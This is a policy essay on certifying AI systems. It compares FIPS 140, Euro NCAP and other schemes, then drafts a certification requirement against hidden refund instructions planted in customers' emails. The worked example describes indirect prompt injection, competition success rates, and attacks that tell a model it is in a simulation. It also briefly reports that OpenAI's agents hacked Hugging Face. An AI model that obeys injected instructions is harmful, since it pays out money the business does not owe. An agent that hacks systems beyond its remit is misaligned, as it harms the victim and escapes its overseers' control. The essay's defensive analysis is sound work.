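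Open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, make it harder to define what a certificate covers. A developer can certify the version on its own servers, with filters that block dangerous requests, but a user who downloads the model can leave out the filters and retrain it not to refuse. If the certificate is about preventing dangerous misuse, the laboratory should therefore test a copy whose safeguards capable people have tried to remove. A certificate for the filtered version should explicitly exclude downloaded copies.

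Laws about catastrophic risk leave out most of the harm that AI is already known to cause. If a faulty AI system overcharged ten million people by $50 each, the damage would be $500 million, half the amount that Illinois treats as catastrophic. Even a larger total might not count as the single incident that the law requires. A hiring tool that rejected thousands of qualified applicants because of their race would fall far below the law's threshold.

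Developers' proposals are similarly limited. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and the measures that reduce their risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

### Conditions for a useful assessment

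CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, including everyday ones, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT cites New York's law as one whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", and points to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. Local Law 144 illustrates her point, since an employer may publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the tool. CDT also warns against capture and "regulatory moats", meaning requirements that established companies can afford but new competitors can't.

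The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier company to let outsiders examine its training, deployment, oversight and safeguards as well as its models. It calls for several organisations to work on different risks and be free to report where they disagree. It also calls for evaluators to publish what kind of access they had. This would help readers find gaps in coverage, because an evaluator who saw only the finished model could not have judged how the company supervises it internally.

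### The case for a narrow test

Assessors with a limited budget can't meet all these demands equally well. With 3,000 independent attempts and no failures, a laboratory can show with 95% confidence that one kind of harmful response occurs less than 0.1% of the time. If it divides the same attempts equally among ten kinds of harm, it can only show that each occurs less than 1% of the time. The broader certificate looks more impressive, but its upper limit on the harm a customer may care about most is ten times as high.

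When a certificate covers many harms, assessors are also tempted to replace tests with paperwork, because nobody has a good test for every harm. Smart-card evaluation has worked better than most security certification partly because the laboratories concentrate on a small product and a few kinds of attack. This narrow focus can miss flaws such as ROCA, a weakness in key generation, but adding a test of key generation is much easier than repairing a scheme that tests nothing well.

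The main objection to narrow certificates is that people read them broadly. When Local Law 144 took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", as Gerchick and colleagues note. The law did not require this. A narrow test therefore needs an equally narrow name, and the certificate should list the important harms the laboratory did not test for.

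A scheme can limit what it tests without limiting who has to take the test. Local Law 144 would have been more useful if every employer with a screening tool had to publish the same few figures, even without any new measure of bias. For AI, a legislature could start with one or two harms that laboratories can measure well, require every company whose system can cause them to test for them, and let a regulator order repairs. The legislature could add other harms as tests become available, and the certificate should list them as untested until then.

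## Keeping certificates and standards current

A certificate describes a product as it was when it was tested. Afterwards, the maker changes the product, attackers find new methods, and the standard goes out of date. The American programme for certifying encryption has struggled with all three. Europe's crash-test programme has coped better, partly because carmakers don't need its ratings to sell cars.

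### A validated version or a patched one

A cryptographic module is the software or hardware in a product that encrypts data and guards the keys. American federal agencies must use modules that meet a government standard, FIPS 140. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that the government treats data encrypted any other way as unprotected plaintext. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, then NIST and its Canadian counterpart review their reports and issue certificates, normally for five years. The Go programming language's module, for example, has a "sunset date" of 12 November 2031 in NIST's register.

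The government's review has often taken much longer than the tests. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, put the testing at two to four months and the wait afterwards at 13 to 15 months. At that time, 23 laboratories were sending reports to a programme with about 15 staff. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Amazon module took 377 days to go from submission to the final stage, 301 of them in the first waiting stage. Sec-certs recorded 341 days for an Intel module, including 250 in that first stage.

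The programme's managers hoped to cut the wait to six months by the end of 2025 and clear the queue by mid-2026. They missed the second target, but the queue has shrunk. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules on 26 November 2026, down from 236 in September 2025. Of the 173 modules named on the list, only 13 were still waiting for a review to start, nine of them for less than a month. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. A laboratory must pay NIST's fee before a review can begin, so the delay may not be NIST's fault.

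A certificate covers one exact version of a module. If the maker repairs a security flaw, the repaired version has no certificate until a laboratory has tested it and the government has reviewed the result. Until then, the rules count it as no encryption. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) still strongly recommends patching first and then applying for an expedited review, which in effect advises agencies to run the repaired version before it is certified.

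OpenSSL, a free encryption library used in much internet software, shows how often this problem comes up. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 flaws announced after the release of version 3.1.2, which has a certificate until March 2030. Six affect the certified part of the software, though one of these occurs only in a later version. One flaw lets an attacker learn about a secret key by measuring how long the module takes to sign something. The suggested workaround is to avoid that type of signature "where an attacker can be running in the same datacenter", which a customer of a large cloud company can hardly rule out.

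The other 51 flaws were outside the certified module, so OpenSSL could repair them without affecting the certificate. A small certified part is therefore easier to keep current as well as to test. But makers still have little reason to patch what is inside it. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certifying a hardware module can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* found no recorded public update after certification for 324 of 415 modules, or 78%. Many of those certificates were recent, so some makers may have had nothing to repair yet. In a comment on the article, Peter Hesse blames the rules, because any maker that changes its code has to go back into the queue.

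New protections arrive late for the same reason. In April 2025, OpenSSL released version 3.5, with encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. The version was certified about 19 months later, in November 2026 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Browsers were already using such encryption by then, but only 23 of the 854 certificate records Hurst examined covered either of the two main new methods.

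### Six years' notice of a new standard

Replacing the standard took even longer than updating the modules. The government began accepting modules under a new edition, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020, and over the next two years it stopped taking applications for new FIPS 140-2 certificates. On 21 September 2026 the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates lost their active status. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems but not in new ones.

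NIST had announced the cut-off by September 2020, when it already described the backlog as significant. Makers had six years to prepare but spent much of that time in the queue. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratories. It gave cloud companies three options and said it "cannot and will not" help them decide. They could switch to a module with a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the old module, or move early to one still under review. Companies that chose either of the last two had to record the module as an open vulnerability.

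The government had tried a shortcut in June 2024, when it began issuing two-year interim certificates to modules that had entered the queue before that January. The testing laboratory atsec objected in *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024) that these certificates gave less assurance because the review was less rigorous. NIST says they greatly sped up its work, but Lawlor thinks they did not shorten the wait much. They also expire three years sooner than ordinary certificates, so some of the work avoided in 2024 will have needed doing by now.

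NIST is also trying to automate part of the review. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, describes a system in which laboratories submit evidence in a structured form that software can check. This should help with missing or inconsistent documents, although people will still have to judge whether a design is sound. The work began with a workshop in 2020 and is still at the draft stage.

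### Crash ratings with a date

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. A carmaker can legally sell a car with no stars, but private buyers and company fleet managers consider the ratings.

Carmakers learn years in advance how Euro NCAP's tests will change. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* dates the roadmap for the current decade to November 2022, more than three years before the 2026 tests began, and describes plans for 2029. Slides from Euro NCAP (2025) show earlier roadmaps from 2010, 2014 and 2017. The 2026 revision is the largest since 2009, and Euro NCAP will now update the tests every three years (Euro NCAP, 2025). A carmaker needs several years to design a new model, so an unannounced change would mostly lower the ratings of cars it could no longer change.

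Each rating also includes its year. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, although the car had changed much less than the tests had. A shopper comparing two five-star cars can use the year to see whether one passed an older, easier test.

If a maker significantly improves a car's safety, Euro NCAP can reassess it. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* applies all the requirements in force at that time, but testers may skip parts of the assessment that the change does not affect. Euro NCAP then publishes the new rating beside the old one. Hesse complains partly that the public list for FIPS 140 has no similar record of changes, so a module that its maker has repaired eleven times looks the same as one that nobody has changed.

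Some of the equipment Euro NCAP rewarded later became compulsory. It began giving points for automatic emergency braking in 2014, and the European Union required this in new types of car from July 2022. Euro NCAP had also given points for simple speed-limiting devices since 2009. In July 2022 the EU began requiring new types to have a more advanced version, intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car. The ratings were not the only reason for these laws, but by the time legislators acted, many cars on sale already had the equipment and there were established ways to test it.

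Euro NCAP then raised its own requirements again. Testers will check on public roads whether speed assistance shows the correct limit, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026), a summary by the road-safety group ETSC. They can do this without waiting for the EU to amend its law.

Advance notice also lets manufacturers design for the test. The first two cars rated under the 2026 rules, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both got five stars, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. This is mostly good in crash testing, because a car that protects a dummy in a realistic collision will usually protect a person. An AI scheme could also announce in advance which harms it will test for and how strict the limits will be, while keeping the prompts secret so that developers can't train for them.

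### How long earlier schemes took

The dates below come from the histories of the older schemes. A dash means the step has not happened, was not needed, or has no clear date. The table leaves out FIPS 140 because it was a government standard from the start, and Euro NCAP because it rates cars without certifying them.

| Scheme | First informal practice | First written standard | First accredited certification | First legal force |
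|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and fire safety (UL) | 1894 | 1903 | 1988 | Early 1970s |
| Computer security (Orange Book, Common Criteria) | About 1970 | 1983 | About 1999 | 1987 |
| Information security management (ISO/IEC 27001) | 1992 | 1995 | By 2000 | – |
| Accountants' security reports (SOC 2) | 1992 | 2011 | – | – |
| Website privacy seals | 1997 | 2022 | – | – |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 2001 | 2004 | 2006 | 2009 |
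| Connected devices (EN 303 645) | 2018 | 2020 | – | 2024 |
| AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) | – | 2023 | 2024 | – |

Several entries depend on a choice about what to count. The legal date for UL is when federal workplace rules began to require approved equipment, but many cities had required it decades earlier. The card companies' own council, not a national accreditation body, approves PCI DSS assessors. The 2022 date for privacy seals is when European authorities approved the first EU-wide criteria.

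The median time from informal practice to a written standard is nine years across seven schemes. The median from written standard to accredited certification is about five years across five schemes, and from written standard to legal force it is four and a half years across four. These medians are fragile. Excluding SOC 2 and the privacy seals, which have the most debatable dates, lowers the first median to three years.

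The quickest schemes started from an existing text. The card companies merged lists of rules they already enforced, and ETSI turned a British code into a European standard in under two years. ISO/IEC 42001 had accredited certifiers within about a year because firms that audited other management systems could add it to their services. The card companies also had a reason to hurry because they were losing money.

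The long delays have less in common. American fire-safety testing laboratories had no formal recognition until 85 years after the first standard, mostly because few people saw a need for it while UL had almost no rivals. The government ran the Orange Book evaluations itself, so there were no private laboratories to accredit until it changed the system. The accountants who profited from SAS 70 reports were in no rush to replace them. In these schemes, technical difficulty seems to have caused less delay than a lack of demand for the next step.

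The table leaves out schemes that ended early, most of which left few records, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that an informal test will ever become a certificate. It also makes the process look faster than it is, because a practice that has gone 20 years without a written standard has no interval to count. BBBOnLine's privacy seal is one of the few failures with a well-documented history.

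### How fast AI changes

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress with *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

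If that continued through a three-year standards project, the total would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024). Growth would be about 1.8-fold over a quarter, about tenfold over a year, and nearly fortyfold over the 19 months between OpenSSL's release and its certificate.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But small errors compound over long periods. If the true doubling time were 10% shorter or longer than 3.6 months, growth would be anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold over three years, but between 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold over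 a quarter. A committee can plan with some confidence for the next quarter, but not for the state of AI in three years.

This trend compares new models with older ones, so it does not apply to a certified system that stays the same. If a developer freezes a model, its instructions and its tools, a laboratory that repeats the test a year later should get the same result, apart from chance. A time horizon also measures the length of tasks a model can complete, not how often it gives harmful responses, so a tenfold increase in the time horizon of the best models does not mean that a certified chatbot has become ten times more dangerous.

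The certificate can still become misleading. People may learn to get more out of the same model, as OpenAI did when it tripled a score by changing two settings. Attackers may also use newer models to find weaknesses in the old one. Unmitigated Risk makes the same point about encryption modules, since AI keeps getting better at finding flaws in unchanged code. If a developer does not freeze its product, it may put a new model behind the same name, and the trend then applies fully.

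The pace is a bigger problem for the standard. Suppose a committee starts writing tests of dangerous abilities today, using tasks that take a skilled person up to a day. If the trend holds, the models on sale when it finishes will be able to do tasks that would take that person years, and nearly all of them will get top marks. The committee will also have had no reason to consider dangers that appear only when a model works unsupervised for months. By contrast, a limit on how often a chatbot reveals one customer's data to another could stay useful for a long time, because customers will still want that protection.

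### What each remedy costs

An expiry date is the simplest remedy because nobody has to judge whether anything has changed. But certificates then expire even when nothing has changed, and assessors have to redo the work. The FIPS 140 programme has more than 1,000 active certificates and about 15 staff. If every maker renewed, a five-year term would bring in about 200 renewals a year, or 13 per staff member, and a one-year term would bring in about 1,000, or 67 each. A scheme that shortens its certificate terms without hiring more assessors will probably develop a backlog, and then face demand for interim certificates.

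Another problem with expiry dates for AI is that a company may replace a model long before its certificate runs out. A scheme could also require a new test after events such as a change of model, a new tool, a major change to the instructions, or the publication of an attack that works on similar systems. A minor change might need only part of the test, as in a Euro NCAP reassessment.

For these triggers to work, someone must decide which changes matter. If the company decides, it can call almost anything minor. If every change counts, the company has a reason to postpone safety repairs, as makers of encryption modules do. The FIPS 140 rules suggest a compromise for urgent repairs, in which the company patches at once and submits the new version for expedited testing. An AI scheme could let a company that does this keep its certificate for, say, 30 days, with a public note that the new version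 is untested. This would avoid NIST's awkward position of recommending software that its own rules do not accept.

Regular retests catch changes that the company did not report. If a system gets worse at a random time and the next test detects it, the certificate will have been wrong for an average of six months under yearly tests, or six weeks under quarterly ones like AIUC-1's. But more tests mean more false alarms. In the worked example of a 1% limit on harmful responses, a system with a true rate of 0.5% passed the 3,140-attempt test 95% of the time. It would pass four in a row only about 81% of the time (0.95^4), so nearly one in five such systems would fail at least once a year by chance. The scheme would need to decide in advance what happens after a single failure, such as a larger test on new prompts before anyone withdraws the certificate. It would also have to pay for at least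 12,560 attempts a year per system instead of 3,140.

Those remedies keep the certificate current but do not update the standard. A scheme can make the standard easier to update by separating the parts that change slowly from the parts that change quickly. FIPS 140-3 takes its general requirements from a 2012 international standard, while NIST (2019) set up a separate series of documents for updates, replacements and additions. NIST's *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods* later moved the lists of approved encryption methods onto web pages so that officials could change them faster. An AI standard could similarly keep the decision rule, the assessor's independence and the content of the report unchanged for several years, and put the prompts, attack methods and test setups in annexes that a small technical group revises every few months.

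Replaceable annexes let the requirements change without much public debate. Lawlor expects FIPS 140's evolving guidance to become "de facto additional constraints", much as the Orange Book's interpretations did. The group that controls the annexes also controls how hard the test is, and for AI that group would probably include many employees of the developers. A certificate would have to name the annex version, or buyers could not compare it with an older one. At every revision, the group could also run the old and new versions on the same few systems and publish both sets of results to show whether the test had become easier.

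Continuous monitoring is the most extensive approach because assessors watch the system in use instead of returning at intervals. They could sample conversations, count incidents, or work inside the developer's organization. The main drawbacks of sampling are the intrusion on users' privacy and the expense of reading the thousands of conversations it can take to find a rare failure.

Evaluators who work inside a company have a better chance of noticing changes before release, but they may lose their independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving embedded outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician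 who audits AI companies, expects auditors to befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that access is hard to get from outside. Rotating the evaluators every year or so would limit the friendships, but newcomers would repeatedly have to learn systems that may have changed by the time they understand them.

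## Drafting a certifiable requirement from an AI evaluation

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. The staff worry that a customer could hide an instruction in an email, perhaps in white text below the signature, that makes the agent issue a refund the shop doesn't owe. Before launch, they write a few dozen such emails and check whether the agent pays. To turn this informal test into a certification requirement, someone has to decide everything from which attacks to include to when the certificate expires.

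### How often hidden instructions work

Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) is relevant because it tests customer-service agents, but it covers only instructions that the user types directly. The agents also had no tools, so the tests can show what an agent says about a refund but not whether it would pay one.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition that is a better basis. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models current in late 2025. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign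 of it in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged 4.8% for tool-using agents like the shop's.

These rates are too low for the shop's purposes because it loses its money whether or not the agent hides what it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the more resistant models did so in 1% to 3%. But unlike a dishonest customer, the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks. A real customer, however, can write again after a refusal, which the competition did not allow.

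The choice of attacks affects the result as much as the choice of model. Rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all the models raised the attack success rate from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, the weakest model in the rerun, worked on Opus. A laboratory could therefore pass almost any strong model by picking weak attacks. These models are also about a year old. Only 16% of the same attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, so a certification scheme would need new measurements before setting a limit.

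### A first draft

The draft below uses the 1% limit and the 3,140-attempt test from the earlier worked example.

1. **Scope.** The certificate covers email agents that can issue refunds without a person's approval. It covers one failure, a wrongful refund caused by instructions hidden in a customer's email.
2. **System version.** The certificate names the model version, the agent's instructions, its tools and any filters.
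3. **Attack set.** The laboratory takes its attacks from a secret pool, which the scheme's owner renews every quarter through a public competition.
4. **Trials.** The laboratory sends 3,140 different attack emails, once each.
5. **Limit.** The agent may issue a wrongful refund in at most 1% of attacks.
6. **Decision rule.** The system passes if it issues 22 wrongful refunds or fewer.
7. **Assessor.** The laboratory is accredited for this test and has found at least 24 of 30 flaws planted in a practice agent.
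8. **Payment.** The company chooses the laboratory and pays a fixed fee, whatever the result.
9. **Report.** The laboratory publishes the system version, the number of attacks and failures, and the verdict.
10. **Retest.** A new model, a new tool or a major change to the instructions requires a new test.
11. **Expiry.** The certificate lasts twelve months.

Even the more resistant models of late 2025 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, so a company that relied on the model alone would probably have failed to meet the limit. It could pass by adding ordinary software rules, such as one that allows refunds only to the card that paid for the order and only up to the order's price. The draft allows this because the laboratory tests the whole system. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend using such defences rather than relying on the model's training.

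Competitions seem able to supply enough attacks, and the researchers plan to update theirs every quarter. They published their testing software and 95 attacks but kept most of the attacks secret, except that they gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. This helps developers fix their models, but a certification scheme would have to retire each attack before sharing it.

### Where the draft repeats old mistakes

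The term "wrongful refund" is as unclear as "named object" was in the Orange Book. An agent might repeat the hidden instruction, promise a refund without paying it, or pay half of what the attacker wanted. *Divide and Inject* (2026) has a useful rule for such cases, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent acts on the instruction rather than merely reading it. For refunds, the payment log is enough to identify a wrongful refund without an AI judge, provided that every test account has a known entitlement. The entitlements also have to be the same for every company. Otherwise a shop could write a refund policy so generous that hardly any payment would break it, much as managers chose their own controls for SAS 70 reports.

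An agent that refuses every refund would pass the first draft. *ContextLure* (2026) measures both how often an attack succeeds and how often the agent still completes the user's real task while under attack. The refund test needs a similar measure of task completion.

The 3,140 emails may also be less varied than their number suggests. In the competition, 63 successful attacks used nearly the same text to tell the model that it was in a simulated environment. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Suppose the laboratory's emails were ten variants each of 314 templates, and the variants of a template tended to succeed or fail together (a resemblance of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1). A system exactly at the 1% limit would then pass about a quarter of the time instead of 5%, because its failures would be clustered and many tests would include only a few clusters.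 The researchers found the near-copies with software that compares the meaning of texts. A laboratory could do the same and keep one email from each group.

Twenty-two successful emails could still be very expensive for the shop, because thieves reuse attacks that work. For many of the models, including the Claude and GPT families, at least half of the attacks that had succeeded once succeeded again in the rerun. A thief who sent one such email from 100 accounts could expect about 50 refunds. The requirement therefore needs both a limit on the failure rate and a test of whether the shop notices a repeated attack.

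Under clause 8, the company could hire a more lenient laboratory next time, the same problem as with TRUSTe and the Gujarat auditors. A fixed fee also doesn't address help in kind. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR also worked with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator that needs such a gift can't easily continue if the company withdraws it, though neither fact shows that METR was lenient with OpenAI. A refund test should need far less computing, so the fee could cover it.

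Customers might also read "certified" too broadly, as they did with Heartland's PCI DSS assessments. The test does not cover an agent that tells one customer another's address, or ordinary lies, such as a false claim that a parcel never arrived, which an agent could believe even if it resists hidden instructions. The first draft also does not stop a company from submitting a more cautious configuration than the one its customers will use. The certificate could then resemble the C2 rating for Windows NT, which applied only to a computer without a network.

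A twelve-month certificate would outlast four editions of the quarterly attack set. CDEI found that more detailed certificates generally have to be valid for a shorter time, and this certificate would name both an exact version and a specific edition of the attack set. But FIPS 140 discourages security repairs, and the scheme must avoid doing the same.

### The revised requirement

The revised text uses "shall" throughout, so that an assessor can record a failure against each clause. Its title is "Resistance to refund instructions hidden in customers' emails".

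1. **Scope.** The certificate shall cover one email agent that can issue refunds without a person's approval. Its first page shall state that the laboratory did not test for customers' lies, leaks of personal data or attacks through other channels.
2. **System version.** The company shall submit the system as its customers will use it, and shall list the model version, instructions, tools, filters and payment rules.
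3. **Attack set.** The scheme's owner shall issue a numbered edition every quarter, containing only attacks that no developer has seen and one from each group of similar texts. The people who write the attacks shall know only what a customer could find out. The owner shall try each edition on a frozen reference agent and adjust the mix until 4% to 6% of the attacks succeed.
4. **Trials.** The laboratory shall run 3,140 attacks once each, with up to three follow-up emails per attack. Half of the attack emails shall also contain a genuine request.
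5. **Limit.** A wrongful refund is any payment above the test account's entitlement or to anybody else. The agent shall issue one in at most 1% of attacks and shall settle at least 90% of the genuine requests correctly.
6. **Decision rule.** The system shall issue no more than 22 wrongful refunds. The laboratory shall then send 100 reworded copies of each successful attack from different accounts, and the system shall stop paying or involve a person before the tenth wrongful refund.
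7. **Assessor.** The laboratory shall be accredited for this test, find at least 24 of 30 planted flaws, and correctly measure a control agent whose failure rate the owner has set.
8. **Payment.** The owner shall assign laboratories at random and pay them a fixed fee, including computing costs, from a pool that the companies fund. A second laboratory shall repeat one test in five, chosen at random.
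9. **Report.** The owner shall publish the edition, the results for clauses 5 and 6, and every test that the company has started, including those it abandoned.
10. **Retest.** The company shall obtain a new test before it changes the model, tools or payment rules, or makes a major change to the instructions. It may put an urgent security repair into use at once if it applies for a test within 30 days and the public register marks the new version as untested. A system that has failed shall not be tested again unchanged.
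11. **Expiry.** The certificate shall last six months.

The reference agent in clause 3 keeps one edition from being much easier than the next. If the true rate is 5%, chance would shift the measured rate by less than one percentage point in most trials of 3,140 attacks. However, attacks that barely fool the reference agent may become trivial for newer systems to resist, so the owner could replace the agent once a year and run one edition on both the old and new agents.

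A pilot would have to test the proposed thresholds of 1%, 90% and ten refunds. The 1% limit may be too strict for a shop that caps refunds at $20 and too lenient for one that sells jewellery. The revision is also more expensive because a system with 22 failures, for example, would have to handle another 2,200 emails. A company that sells the same agent to many shops could spread the cost by certifying one standard configuration, but the certificate would not cover a shop that changed the payment rules.

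The wording of a requirement can't make companies want the certificate. PCI DSS spread because organizations with money at risk insisted on it. The closest equivalents here are insurers that cover fraud and large retailers that buy agents from software companies. These insurers and retailers could also notice if certified agents kept paying out wrongly.

### Which AI evaluations are ready to certify

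| Readiness | Practices | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Documented safety processes, incident reporting, tests of fixed security rules | An assessor can compare records or get a clear yes or no |
| Once laboratories agree | Resistance to hidden instructions, rates of harmful or invented answers, bias measures, scores on ability tests | A laboratory can count failures, but the count depends on its prompts and setup |
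| Not yet | Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or has no harmful aims | A test can find the ability or the aim but can't show that it is absent |

Processes and incident reports are ready to be written into certifiable requirements because assessors already know how to check them. UKAS accredits certifiers for AI management systems, and an auditor can compare a company's internal log of incidents with the reports it filed. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* names documented safety frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits as the essential elements of a national standard that could develop from the California, New York and Illinois laws.

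Some security tests are ready for the same reason. A laboratory can check whether the shop's payment software blocks a refund above the order price by requesting one, and every competent laboratory should get the same result. The revised refund requirement is not ready because, although its clauses are precise, nobody has yet checked whether several laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same agent. Until an interlaboratory trial has checked this, the scheme's owner could run the requirement as a pilot that publishes results without a pass or fail.

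Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a laboratory gets a model to produce a working plan for a weapon, it has shown that the model can do this. If the laboratory fails, the model may lack the ability, or the laboratory may have used a poor setup, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. Claims about a model's aims are even harder to establish because there is no agreed way to measure an aim.

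These tests are still worth running, and may matter more than any of the others. An assessor can report that a team with a certain level of skill and access spent 400 hours trying to get the model to do something and failed. Such a report is closer to an accountant's report of findings than to a certificate, and readers would have to judge for themselves whether 400 hours was enough.

### The dispute over certifying now or later

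California's SB 813, which sets up a state system for approving AI assessors, started an argument about timing. As the bill's sponsor, Fathom (2026) promoted it from outside the legislature. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that the approach relies on qualified experts and keeps up with the technology "instead of freezing a single test into law". The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

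OpenAI announced its support for the bill on 9 September 2026, the day Governor Newsom signed it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes on the company's behalf that it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, because federal policymakers could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. OpenAI thinks California can help establish those rules until Congress acts. The company had not endorsed some of the earlier California bills, and says it reconsidered after the recent jump in AI capabilities. Lehane concedes that no first step will be perfect but considers waiting too long the greater risk.

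Anthropic had endorsed the bills in August, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The statement Gizmodo quotes is mostly about a lawful and verifiable way for companies to pace the release of powerful models. Outside assessors could presumably help verify such an agreement, but Anthropic does not say so in that statement.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both SB 813 and the companion bill on registering auditors, AB 1405. Its members include Microsoft, IBM and also OpenAI, which came out in favour two weeks after the association's last letter against SB 813. In that letter, BSA (2026) calls the framework premature because California has not decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should examine. It makes several more specific objections:

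- An assessor does not have to show a minimum of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation under a recognised system or independently validated methods.
- Customers, courts and the public may trust an assessor just because the state has approved it.
- Early approval could favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field has matured.
- Courts may treat an audit as relevant evidence, so companies may feel they have to buy one even though the law calls it voluntary.

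In an earlier statement, BSA said the two bills "put the cart before the horse" and would add a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA, a technology association, had similarly objected that AB 1405 came before comprehensive standards and qualified auditors existed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

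BSA's point about trust is its strongest, and the history of TRUSTe supports it. Its proposed alternatives are less convincing. BSA wants California to build on recognised accreditation, which still lacks a standard for testing how a model behaves. It also recommends risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies would carry out themselves. These can help a company find problems, but they give outsiders no way to check the company's account.

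Fathom and BSA both worry about locking in an immature test, but they see the danger arising in different ways. Fathom proposes approving assessors and letting them choose their methods, which avoids writing one test into law but makes different assessors' results hard to compare. The assessors' methods could also become customary without any law, as happened with SAS 70 reports. CDEI adds that a badly chosen measurement can reward the wrong behaviour, and advises schemes to keep monitoring and refining their measurements.

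How often to assess is also in dispute. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other large companies over a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations of catastrophic risks every four months. OpenAI says it supports independent audits in the legislation, so the companies may disagree more about the details than about whether to use outside evaluators. METR's time horizons double about every four months, so a yearly audit would miss a lot of progress. But evaluators on a four-month cycle would have little time to improve their methods between reports.

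### What evidence would settle it

An interlaboratory trial would test BSA's claim that the methods are immature. If six laboratories tested the same frozen agents under the revised refund requirement and nearly always agreed, there would be little reason to delay that certificate. If they often disagreed about agents well away from the limit, getting a certificate now would depend mostly on which laboratory a company was assigned.

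The scheme's owner could find out whether certificates reduce harm by using a lottery to decide which applicants are tested first. If 200 companies applied and the laboratories could test only 100 in the first six months, the owner could draw those 100 at random and compare wrongful refunds in the two groups over the same period. The lottery would avoid the problem that has spoiled most studies of ISO/IEC 27001, which is that companies that seek certification differ from those that don't. The groups might still be too small to reveal a modest effect. Both groups would also need the same check of their payment records, because some companies would never discover that an agent had paid wrongly.

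Researchers could measure false comfort just as easily. They could show purchasing officers the refund certificate, with the list of untested harms on half the copies, and ask whether it covers leaked addresses. They could also check whether certified shops drop other precautions, such as having a person review large refunds. If buyers misread even the copies with the list, a narrow certificate would be more dangerous than its supporters expect.

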